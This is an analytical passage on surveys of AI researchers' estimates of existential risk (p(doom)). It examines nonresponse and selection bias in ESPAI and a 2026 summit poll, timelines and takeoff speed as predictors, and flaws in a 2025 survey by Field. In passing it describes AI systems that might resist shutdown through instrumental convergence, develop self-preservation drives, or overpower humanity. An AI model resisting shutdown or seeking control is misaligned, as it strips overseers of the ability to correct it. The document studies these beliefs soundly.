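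AI Impacts has suggested offering some people much more than $50 to take the survey, which could help it measure bias from nonresponse. If the extra money brought in many new respondents and they gave the same estimates as everyone else, that would be good evidence against serious bias. If their estimates were lower, the difference would give some idea of the size of the bias.

#### People who leave early

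Researchers who object to the questions could also start the survey and quit partway. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. AI Impacts calculates that even if everyone who quit or skipped the extinction question was among the least worried, the median answer would still have been 5%.

A median of 10% in the 2024 round would fall below 10% under the same test. Increasing the number of respondents by 5%, all of them unworried, would lower the share giving at least 10% from 51% to about 48.5%. The completion rate is also less reassuring for the 2022 round, which only 73% finished.

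The 95% also leaves out 492 people who opened the 2023 survey but answered nothing, about 15% of everyone who opened it. AI Impacts says they could see at most three pages of questions and only the third mentioned extinction, so most probably left for other reasons. But if all 492 would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, the share giving it at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall to just below 5%. This is a worst case, but it shows that the people who left without answering are a bigger gap in the evidence than those who stopped partway through.

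#### Respondents and non-respondents

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. They then checked whether groups with different response rates also had different opinions.

| Group | Participation | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Median p(doom) of 5%, the same as academics |
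| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad |
| Researchers with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee | 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, compared with 58% of all respondents |
| Researchers from Asia | 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee | Median p(doom) of 10%, compared with 5% for Europe and North America |

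Correcting these imbalances would barely change the results. Women were only about a tenth of the invited researchers. If their mean estimate was ten percentage points below the men's, raising their share of the sample from 7% to 10% would lower the overall mean by 0.3 points. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave higher risk estimates and expected HLMI 11 years earlier, so their lower response rate probably made the survey slightly too optimistic.

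Comparing demographics can't rule out a bias within each group, because public records don't contain people's p(doom) estimates. Two professors with the same age, country and citation count may differ in how much they worry about AI, and only the more worried one may reply.

The largest difference in the table, between industry and academia, corresponds to a ratio of about 1.6. If worry affected participation as much as working in industry did, the true share of worried researchers in the 2024 round would be about 40% instead of 51%. For the true share to be 25%, worry would need to have about twice that effect. That is possible, since a person's opinions about AI may matter more than their employer does to whether they fill in a survey about it.

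#### Refusals and enthusiasts

Some researchers refuse because of what they think the survey will be used for. In 2024, AI Impacts included a link for people to explain why they weren't taking part. Only twelve did, and two gave reasons connected with their opinions: that such research helps campaigns to slow AI down, and that it draws attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

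Two people out of twelve is far too few for an estimate, and people who explain themselves probably have stronger views than the rest. The others' reasons can also be hard to interpret, because someone who says they have no time might have made time for a subject that worried them. AI Impacts thinks about 10% of non-respondents could have refused because of their opinions, though it doubts the number is that high. If 10% did, none of them were worried, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the share in the 2024 round would fall from 51% to about 46%.

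AI safety researchers, by contrast, are probably more likely to reply. AI Impacts says many know about the survey, and a few wrote to make sure their colleagues had received an invitation. But in 2023 only 10.3% of respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if every one of them gave at least 10% on the general extinction question, removing them all would lower the share of respondents who gave at least 10% from 47% to 41%. The median among people who had thought little about the subject was also 5%.

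This is good evidence that a small group of activists did not produce ESPAI's results, but weaker evidence against a mild bias among ordinary researchers. Those who find AI's future worrying can be slightly more willing to reply, even if they haven't made it a particular interest. A moderate overestimate therefore remains plausible, particularly for the 2024 round, which had a lower response rate. Portfolio's account of that round doesn't mention a new comparison with non-respondents.

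### How worried people enter AI safety

Among safety specialists, the main source of bias is career choice, which happens long before any survey. For example, a group of 1,000 young researchers might include 200 with a p(doom) of 30% and 800 with one of 3%, for a mean of 8.4%. If 10% of the worried group and 1% of the others choose a career in AI safety, the new field has 20 worried members and 8 others, with a mean of about 22%. That is more than twice the mean of the original group, although nobody has learned anything new or changed their mind. A survey of the field would still find a mean of 22% if everyone responded.

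People who come to think the danger is small may also leave the field because they have less reason to stay, and surveys of the field would no longer include them. Funders and employers could strengthen this effect by preferring applicants who take the risk seriously.

Safety specialists can be right about the risk even if they chose the field because they were already worried about AI. Most people who study pandemics chose the subject because they thought pandemics were dangerous, and they are right. But nobody can check p(doom) against past cases, so agreement among safety specialists provides less independent evidence than the same agreement among people who entered the field for unrelated reasons.

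People who work on AI safety could also give higher estimates because they know the arguments better. To separate knowledge from selection, researchers could ask people for their p(doom) before they start studying AI safety and again several years later, including those who have left the field. If estimates rose as people learned more, selection could not fully explain the difference, though the people around them might have influenced them as much as the arguments did.

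### The Summit's invitation list

When the organizers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security published their survey, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the event had selected people who already held similar views. He associated those views with effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good, and with two of its hubs, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. He guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

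Kulveit described an echo chamber in which organizers invite people partly for their views, tell them to read memos by central figures in the same circle, poll them and then present the results as what leaders in the field think. He was particularly concerned about the finding that most attendees wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, because several widely read memos had recommended that work.

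The organizers thought Kulveit was describing a real effect but exaggerating its size. They accepted that an event about existential risk would select for people who shared certain views, that the agenda and some of the most popular memos had emphasized human takeovers, and that some attendees had read them before answering. But many had probably answered before reading much, and attendees' own votes soon determined which memos were most prominent.

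Another commenter listed five groups with different outlooks from the circle Kulveit described, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers and people at Anthropic. One attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented. titotal added that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety. He also said that people concerned about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a summit.

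These objections point in different directions. Inviting more AI ethicists and academics would probably have lowered the average p(doom), while inviting more people from MIRI and the pause campaign would have raised it. If Kulveit's 30% is right and the rest of the field has a mean of 20%, the mean for the whole field would be about 24%, below the Summit's 34%. If the rest has a mean of 60%, the overall mean would be about 52%. The memos are a more serious problem for the question about priorities than for p(doom), because they argued directly about where the field should direct its effort.

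Attendees with an unusually high or low estimate might also have been less willing to let the organizers publish their answers, even anonymously.

### How selection changes correlations

A biased sample can also misrepresent which beliefs go together, for example by leaving out part of the range of answers. In the earlier example of five invented respondents, the correlation between years until AGI and p(doom) was −0.5. If a survey reached only the three people with a p(doom) of at least 15%, the correlation would be −0.33. Almost no safety specialists have a very low p(doom), so correlations may also be weaker among them than among researchers in general.

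Selection can do more than weaken a correlation. In a hypothetical group of 400 researchers, each has a short or long timeline and a high or low p(doom), and a high p(doom) is more common among those with short timelines. The table shows how many of them answer under two response patterns.

| | Everyone invited | High p(doom) triples the chance of replying | Long timeline with low p(doom) makes a reply unlikely |
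|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline, high p(doom) | 120 | 36 | 48 |
| Short timeline, low p(doom) | 80 | 8 | 32 |
| Long timeline, high p(doom) | 80 | 24 | 32 |
| Long timeline, low p(doom) | 120 | 12 | 12 |
| Share with high p(doom), short timeline | 60% | 82% | 60% |
| Share with high p(doom), long timeline | 40% | 67% | 73% |
| Correlation of short timeline with high p(doom) | 0.20 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

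In the middle column, 30% of people with a high p(doom) reply and 10% of the others do, regardless of their timelines. The sample greatly overstates how worried researchers are, since 75% of respondents have a high p(doom), compared with 50% of everyone invited. But the correlation among respondents is close to the correlation among everyone invited. A survey that gives a poor estimate of the average p(doom) can therefore still be a reasonable guide to which beliefs predict it.

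The last column shows a more troubling case, in which 40% of people reply if they have a short timeline, a high p(doom) or both, because either belief makes the subject seem important to them. Only 10% of the others reply. People with long timelines are now in the sample mostly because they have a high p(doom), so the correlation reverses and short timelines seem to go with a low p(doom).

The same pattern of replies can create a correlation that doesn't exist among everyone surveyed. If each of the four categories had 100 people, timelines and p(doom) would be unrelated in the full group. But among those who replied, 50% of people with short timelines would have a high p(doom), compared with 80% of those with long timelines, which gives a correlation of −0.30.

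Combining groups can create a correlation between beliefs that are unrelated within each group. Suppose a survey includes 50 safety specialists and 50 academics, and that 80% of the specialists but only 20% of the academics have short timelines, with the same percentages for a high p(doom). Even with no relationship inside either group, the correlation across all 100 people is 0.36, because safety specialists are more likely to hold both beliefs. Reporting the correlation separately for each group would reveal the problem, but small surveys often have too few people in each group to do this reliably.

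## Timelines and takeoff speed as predictors

At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was only −0.25 and, with 59 respondents, could be due to chance. There is even less evidence on takeoff speed. ESPAI has asked about it since 2016, but Grace and colleagues report those answers separately from the risk estimates, so their results don't show whether people who expect a fast takeoff also give higher risk estimates.

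### Why an earlier date might matter

The usual argument is that early AGI would leave too little time to prepare. Portfolio calls the expected date a key question because it determines how long society, regulators and developers have to solve the safety problems. If alignment takes thirty more years of research, AGI in 2032 would come far too early, but AGI in 2060 might leave enough time.

But the number of years before AGI is a poor measure of preparation. Researchers may learn more from one year with a nearly human-level system than from ten years with weak ones, in which case most of the useful work can only happen shortly before AGI arrives. Extra years also matter little to someone who thinks alignment is easy or practically impossible. They should matter most to people who think it is hard but solvable.

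An early date can even be reassuring, because AGI that arrives in the next few years will probably resemble today's models, which researchers have already studied. AGI in 2070 could have a design nobody has thought of yet.

People with short timelines may also have a less powerful system in mind. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 22.3% said AGI already exists. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. Those researchers have the shortest possible timelines, but they think AGI has arrived and humanity has so far survived it, so they could easily be less worried than a colleague who expects something far more powerful in 2035.

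### The effect of a deadline

Part of the relationship between timelines and p(doom) can come from the question itself. If only AGI can cause doom, an estimate for 2100 is the chance of AGI by 2100 multiplied by the chance of doom if AGI arrives by then. A shorter timeline raises the first factor, even if the respondent doesn't think early AGI is more dangerous than late AGI. The table shows two respondents who differ only in their timelines. Both are sure that AGI will arrive eventually and give it a 20% chance of causing doom shortly after it does.

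| | Short timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2050 | 90% | 30% |
| **P(doom) by 2050** | **18%** | **6%** |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 98% | 80% |
| **P(doom) by 2100** | **19.6%** | **16%** |
| Chance of AGI at any time | 100% | 100% |
| **P(doom) without a deadline** | **20%** | **20%** |

The first respondent's p(doom) is three times the second's when the question sets a deadline of 2050, but they give the same answer when it sets no deadline. A survey that used the 2050 deadline would show a strong correlation between timelines and p(doom) among people like these, even though they consider AGI equally dangerous.

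The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet used that deadline when it asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the risk at 60–80%, while others said it was low and the evidence for it was very weak. Someone who considers AGI extremely dangerous but doesn't expect it until 2060 would also have had to give a low number.

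ESPAI's general extinction question has no deadline, so this effect can't explain differences between its respondents unless some of them think AGI may never arrive. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* converts other groups' estimates into a risk per year, but notes that it can't do this for the researchers' 10%, which has no deadline.

The deadline has a larger effect if the danger continues for as long as AGI exists. At a constant risk of 0.5% a year, AGI that arrives in 2035 has about a 28% chance of causing doom by 2100, but AGI that arrives in 2085 has only about a 7% chance. A late arrival date does less to lower the estimates of people who also fear weaker AI, because weaker AI could cause doom before AGI arrives, for example by helping terrorists design a pathogen.

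The deadline attached to a p(doom) estimate also matters for interpreting the recent alarm among safety researchers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that many who feared rogue superintelligence in perhaps a decade now fear it within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose scenario *AI 2027* had placed an intelligence explosion in 2027, said in autumn 2026 that it seemed to be coming that year after all. Moving an AGI forecast from 2035 to 2027 would greatly raise a person's p(doom) for 2030, but it need not change their p(doom) for 2100. Researchers whose timelines have shortened have good reason to feel more alarmed either way, since they have less time to act.

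### The Summit correlation

The Summit's organizers asked attendees by what year AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, defining AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The answers ranged from 2027 to 2045, with the middle half between 2031 and 2036. These years had a correlation of −0.25 with the attendees' estimates of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, so people who gave later dates tended to give lower risks.

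A 95% confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected this figure. Because r can't go below −1 or above +1, its margin of error is lopsided. The standard method, which the statistician Ronald Fisher devised, therefore converts r to a scale without those limits:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ ln(0.75 / 1.25) ≈ −0.255

On this scale, the standard error depends only on the number of respondents, n:

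1 / √(n − 3) = 1 / √56 ≈ 0.134

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range from −0.517 to +0.007. Converted back to correlations, the interval is −0.48 to +0.01.

The data are therefore compatible with a moderately strong relationship and, just barely, with none. They make it unlikely that longer timelines went with substantially higher risk estimates among people like these. The interval accounts only for chance, not for how the organizers chose whom to invite, so it doesn't apply to AI researchers in general.

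The square of −0.25 is about 0.06, so a straight-line relationship with timelines accounts for about 6% of the variance in the risk estimates. Those estimates had a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points, and using each person's AGI date to predict their estimate would reduce the typical error only to about 23.4 points. Even at the strong end of the interval, timelines would account for 23% of the variance and leave a typical error of about 21 points.

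Even with a low r², average risk estimates can differ noticeably between people with short and long timelines. The attendees' AGI dates probably had a standard deviation of about four years. If so, the best-fit line falls by about 1.5 percentage points for each extra year, and someone who expected AGI in 2031 would typically have given a risk estimate 7 or 8 points higher than someone who expected it in 2036. But estimates varied by far more than that among attendees who gave the same date. The line can't hold far beyond this group's range of dates, because it would predict a negative probability by 2060.

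The wording of the survey's questions may have weakened the correlation. Several attendees said they gave later dates because the definition of AGI included manual jobs, and one would have answered one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. If the danger starts when AI can do AI research, an attendee's views about robots would have affected their date but not their p(doom). The risk question also covered causes other than AI, which have little to do with when AGI arrives.

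The deadline of 2100 probably explains little of the correlation, since even the latest AGI date, 2045, is 55 years earlier. An attendee who expected AGI in 2045 might give it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, while one who expected it in 2027 might give it 99%. If they agreed about everything else, the p(doom) of the attendee with the earlier date would be only a tenth higher. A real correlation of −0.25 would therefore need another explanation, such as a belief that early AGI leaves too little time for alignment, or a shared influence on both answers.

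The attendees' spending priorities offer some support for the first explanation. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards putting in fewer. People with short timelines may fear that alignment won't be ready in time. However, those with longer timelines could consider misaligned AI just as dangerous but expect current alignment work to have more time to succeed.

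### Timelines and risk in ESPAI

ESPAI's forecast date for HLMI has moved much closer since 2022. If shorter timelines raise p(doom), we might have expected its risk estimates to rise too. The table compares the changes in both between rounds, using the general wording of the extinction question for risk.

| Rounds | HLMI date | Median p(doom) | Mean p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | 2059 to 2047 | 5% in both | 15.7% to 16.2% |
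| 2023 to 2024 | 2047 to 2042 | 5% to 10% | 16.2% to 18.3% |

For each year the HLMI date moved, the mean rose about ten times as much after 2023 as it did between 2022 and 2023. But the 2022 mean comes from only 149 people, so the change from 2022 to 2023 has a margin of error of nearly four points. The true rise in that period could easily have been as large as the later one.

The shift in 2023 was also smaller in the near-term forecasts that matter to people worried about being caught unprepared. According to Grace and colleagues, the year by which the pooled forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027, and it had been 2025 in 2016. Researchers had become much more confident that HLMI would arrive by mid-century, but their estimate of the chance of it arriving within a few years had hardly changed.

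Even if the averages were precise, a trend for the whole group couldn't show how timelines and p(doom) are related among individuals. In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, 30 have short timelines and a p(doom) of 20%, and 70 have long timelines and a p(doom) of 10%, so the mean is 13%. A year later, 30 of the second group have switched to short timelines, which adds ten points to each of their estimates. New models have also turned out to be easier to control than expected, which takes three points off everyone's estimate. Now 60 people are at 17% and 40 are at 7%. The mean is still 13%, so it doesn't reveal the large effect of timelines on the people who changed their minds about them.

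Average timelines and average worry can also move together without any individual researcher connecting the two beliefs. Between 2023 and 2024, for example, some researchers may have shortened their timelines while others became more worried. ESPAI surveys different people in each round, so it can't show whether the same researchers changed both answers.

Comparisons between groups have the same weakness, and their results conflict. In 2023, researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI earlier than the others and gave a higher median probability of extinction. But on the question about HLMI's long-run impact, they gave the same median probability of an extremely bad outcome as researchers who had studied in North America (5%), and a higher median probability of an extremely good one (15% compared with 10%).

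A group can expect rapid AI progress without giving a high p(doom). Superforecasters have generally given lower p(doom) estimates than AI experts. Yet in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037. This milestone is well short of AGI, and the groups differ in many other ways.

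ESPAI's data could give a much better answer. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and nearly everyone answered the long-run question, so at least 1,640 answered both. With that many people, a correlation of −0.25 would have a 95% interval of about −0.29 to −0.20, far narrower than the Summit's. The LessWrong post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* links to the full set of anonymized responses, and Grace had already invited readers to analyze the 2022 data. Tom Adamczewski has also released the code for his reanalysis of the 2023 survey for anyone to use, according to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. But no one seems to have published an analysis comparing each respondent's timeline with their risk estimate.

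Respondents asked for years gave much earlier dates than those asked for probabilities, so analyzing the two groups separately would keep this framing effect out of any correlation between timelines and p(doom). Grace and colleagues also recorded answers such as "never" as 100 million years. A few such values would distort an ordinary correlation, so it would be better to rank respondents from the earliest date to the latest and correlate the ranks.

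### Takeoff speed

ESPAI asks three questions about what would happen after HLMI: how likely the feedback-loop argument for a fast takeoff is to be broadly correct, how likely the pace of technological progress is to increase dramatically, and how likely AI is to become vastly better than humans at all professions. The median answers have barely changed since 2016.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
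|---|---|---|---|
| Argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Dramatically faster progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatically faster progress within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Between 2016 and 2023, researchers moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence 14 years earlier without changing their views about what would follow. Median p(doom) was also stable. This is consistent with p(doom) depending more on takeoff speed than on timelines, but also with it depending on neither.

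Takeoff speed could help explain why timelines predict p(doom) so poorly. Suppose one researcher expects HLMI in 2030 and vastly superhuman AI twenty years later, while another expects HLMI in 2045 and vastly superhuman AI two years later. The first has a much shorter timeline, but expects people to have twenty years to study human-level systems before facing far more capable ones. The second expects the more dangerous systems three years earlier, with only two years to learn from the weaker ones. The second researcher could reasonably have the higher p(doom).

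Someone can have a high p(doom) without expecting a fast takeoff. When safety researchers divided the risk among scenarios in 2020, their median estimate for a sudden takeover by a single AI was about the same as for scenarios in which humans gradually lose influence. A slow takeoff might be more dangerous in some ways, because it would give more companies and governments time to build powerful systems and compete with each other. A developer with a sudden, large lead could be more cautious without falling behind.

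Timelines and takeoff are also hard to separate as predictors because the same evidence can change beliefs about both. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. METR's Ajeya Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She expects that systems emerging from a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development could easily overpower humanity. Someone persuaded by this would shorten their timeline, expect a faster takeoff and probably raise their p(doom). A correlation between timelines and p(doom) could then come partly from beliefs about takeoff. The evidence is difficult to judge because, according to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important data.

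The Cybernews poll asked about both self-improving AI and its dangers, but the published totals can't show whether the answers are related. According to Playtech, 47.6% of the researchers thought that AI capable of improving itself already existed or would within two years, and 63.7% found it at least somewhat plausible that such AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. These shares add up to 111.3%, so at least 11.3% and at most 47.6% of the researchers held both views. Among those who expected self-improving AI soonest, the share who found a major risk plausible could therefore be anywhere from under a quarter to 100%.

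ESPAI's public data could also settle this more directly. In 2023, 299 people rated the feedback-loop argument, and nearly all of them will also have answered the long-run question about HLMI. If the correlation between the two answers were 0.2, its 95% interval would run from about 0.09 to 0.31. That would be enough to show that a relationship exists, but not whether it is very weak or moderate. Adding the answers of the 232 people who rated the argument in 2016 and the 386 who did so in 2022 would narrow the interval to about 0.14 to 0.26.

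## Alignment difficulty, AI agency and familiarity as predictors

AI researchers who know more about AI safety tend to be slightly more worried about catastrophe, but nobody has shown that the knowledge causes the worry. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out which beliefs explain their disagreement. His data only weakly support his conclusions that experts hold one of two worldviews, in which AI is either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent, and that many skeptics don't know the safety literature.

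Despite its title, the paper describes no questions in which respondents were asked for a probability. They rated how much they agreed with statements about AI, so the results can show which beliefs are associated with concern, but not with a specific p(doom) such as 5% or 50%.

### Recruitment and questions

Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates that about 10% responded. Most had published papers at NeurIPS. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students in machine learning and about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. The safety researchers came mainly from ERA:AI, a fellowship program in Cambridge that also funded the survey. Invitees needed either a peer-reviewed paper or at least a year's experience in a machine-learning role.

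Respondents first rated how well they knew eight technical concepts. They then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read a short passage, and rated the statements again. They also said when humanity should build AGI, defined as AI better at STEM research than the best human scientists.

The nine statements are based on objections that AI researchers raised in 2022, when Vael Gates interviewed around 100 of them about arguments for existential risk. Field transcribed 42 of the interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments, and reworded the nine most common as statements. The list therefore covers skeptics' objections well, but it leaves out some beliefs that matter to worried people, such as beliefs about how hard alignment is.

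The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement before the reading, and the mean rating in each professional group.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
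| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
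| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers' means probably come from only seven people. Every number in their column is a multiple of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7 and 4.71 is 33/7), which would be very unlikely with any other group size near ten. By the same reasoning, the industry means fit a group of 14 and the academic means a group of 55. If one safety researcher had answered 5 instead of 1, the group's mean would have risen by 0.57.

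Because the sample is small, the margin of error on the difference between safety researchers and academics is about 0.8 to 1 point, depending on the statement. Four differences are clearly larger than that. Safety researchers were much less likely to say the risks are overstated, to trust that an AI could be switched off, or to think AGI is too distant to worry about, and they were more confident that existing methods can produce AGI.

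The groups differed by about half a point or less on the two statements about whether AI will have goals or drives of its own, which could easily be due to chance. The safety researchers therefore stood out much more for doubting that people could control AI than for expecting it to behave like an agent. This fits poorly with the idea that the main disagreement is between people who see AI as a tool and people who see it as an agent.

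At least 20% of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that such risks were overstated, since 77% agreed with the first statement and 43% with the second. Some may have had different catastrophes in mind for the two statements. In written comments, one respondent said that the pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically, and another pointed to harms that build up slowly, such as fake news and inequality. Someone who fears these outcomes could consistently say that people exaggerate the danger of AI destroying humanity. Others may have agreed with the first statement because it sounds responsible.

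### How the two worldviews emerged

Field identified the two worldviews by looking for clusters in a network of correlated answers. He calculated the correlation (r) between each pair of statements, and between each statement and the question about when to build AGI. The network includes the five statements with the strongest correlations, and a line joins any two answers whose correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant.

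People in the "controllable tool" cluster say that AIs will be tools, that we can turn them off and that the risks are overstated. They also tend to want AGI sooner and to know less about AI safety. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expect AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. They tend to know more about safety and are more likely to work on it.

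Few of the lines in the network can be due to chance. With 111 respondents, answers to two unrelated statements would have a correlation of 0.25 or more, in either direction, less than 1% of the time. But a correlation of 0.25 means that the answers share only about 6% of their variance, so knowing that a researcher considers AI a tool would barely improve a guess about whether they trust that AI can be switched off.

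The correlations also don't show that researchers form separate camps. The same statements would correlate if researchers fell along a single scale from relaxed to worried, with most of them near the middle. The spread of the answers can't settle the matter, because two camps and a single central peak can have similar standard deviations. For the statement that AIs will be tools, the standard deviation was 1.07. Two camps, with half of the respondents answering 2 and half answering 4, would give 1.0. A single peak, with 40% answering 3, 20% each answering 2 and 4, and 10% each answering 1 and 5, would give 1.1.

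To find out whether there are two camps, researchers would have to group respondents by all their answers and check whether most fall clearly into one camp or the other. Many seem not to, since industry respondents on average leaned towards agreeing both that AIs will be tools without drives (mean 3.50) and that drives for self-preservation will emerge (mean 3.36).

Two of the five statements in the network are themselves measures of concern. "Catastrophic risks are overstated" is close to "my p(doom) is low", so it can't explain why someone has a low p(doom). The statement that researchers should be concerned has the same problem. Only the other three statements, about tools, off switches and drives, describe beliefs that might make a person more or less worried.

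Whether researchers call the risks overstated depends on whose claims they have in mind, so their answer is an imperfect guide to their p(doom). A researcher with a p(doom) of 10% might call the risks overstated after reading someone who puts it at 99%, while another with a p(doom) of 2% might disagree because their colleagues dismiss the danger entirely.

The belief that we could shut down a misbehaving AI is the most promising of the three possible predictors. Respondents who wanted AGI "soon" rated this statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who thought humanity should never build it. People who believe the statement have less reason to delay AGI, which could explain the difference, but people who are eager for AGI may also be readier to believe it. The question about AGI's arrival was about when it *should* happen, not when it will, so the answers can't show how expected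 timelines relate to concern.

### Familiarity with safety concepts

The familiarity test covered four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. An AI that designs drugs and an AI that trades shares would both be more effective if they had more computing power and nobody switched them off. Both might therefore resist being shut down, even though nobody gave them that goal.

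Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but his results contradict this. The experts could answer "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" or "know it well", and 63% chose one of the first two. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, so they must have heard of it. The 21% is probably the share who knew at least a fair amount about it, which is how Field defines familiarity when discussing another concept.

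Many experts were unfamiliar with the other safety concepts too. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, 58% of scalable oversight, and 77% of coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. But specialized terms are obscure in any field, and 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a type of statistical model used in machine learning.

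The table shows how familiarity with three of the safety concepts correlated with the five statements in the network.

| Concept | AIs will be tools | Risks are overstated | We can turn AIs off | Drives will emerge | Researchers should be concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| Scalable oversight | −0.18 | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Instrumental convergence | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.30 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

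People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated (r = −0.23, 95% CI −0.40 to −0.05). This correlation accounts for about 5% of the variance, and even the strong end of the interval would account for only 16%, although Field concludes that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with low concern.

The link almost disappears with the other measure of concern. The belief that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks had a correlation of only 0.09 with familiarity with instrumental convergence, and −0.06 with familiarity with the alignment problem. If learning about AI safety made people much more worried, the effect should show up in both measures. The correlations may be weak partly because most respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned, which left less variation to explain.

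The paper also makes the correlations look more certain than they are. Its chart marks at least five of the fifteen as significant at the 1% level. With 111 respondents, a correlation must be at least 0.24 in size, positive or negative, to reach that level, and only two of them are that strong. The significance test seems to have used too large a sample size.

Field also compares people above and below a threshold of familiarity. Of those above the threshold for instrumental convergence, 29% thought that future AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41% of those below it. If the familiar group is the 21% from the abstract, it has about 23 members, and the margin of error on the 12-point difference is about 21 points.

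The test measures vocabulary more than understanding. Half of the respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts, but most of them barely knew the term. Because respondents rated their own knowledge, some may have claimed to know a concept because they felt they should. Adding an invented concept to the list would have shown how common this was, and a few quiz questions would have measured understanding directly.

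### Rival explanations

Field suggests that skeptics are often unconvinced because they don't know the safety literature, rather than because they disagree with it. If so, teaching researchers about instrumental convergence should make them more worried. The best support for this in his data is that people who knew the concept better were less likely to trust the off switch, which was the strongest of the fifteen correlations (−0.30). Instrumental convergence bears directly on that trust because it implies that an AI could try to prevent people from switching it off.

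The influence could also run the other way. Researchers who already worry about AI have a reason to read about its dangers, so they are more likely to come across the term than researchers who consider those dangers absurd. The correlation would then be real, but having skeptics read the same papers wouldn't necessarily change their minds.

Joining a community could also cause both familiarity and concern. Someone who takes up an AI safety fellowship learns the field's vocabulary and spends months with people who consider the risk serious. They may absorb their colleagues' level of concern even if the arguments themselves have little effect on them.

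A handful of safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, could account for most of the correlation in this way. Their mean for "risks are overstated" was about 1.75 points lower than everyone else's. If they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two steps higher on the five-step scale, these two gaps alone would produce a correlation of about −0.19, even if knowledge and concern were unrelated within each group. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would be an easy check.

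Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, so a skeptic could use the same reasoning to argue that their fears come from not understanding how AI works. Many researchers seem to believe something like this about other people. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven percent of respondents answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent".

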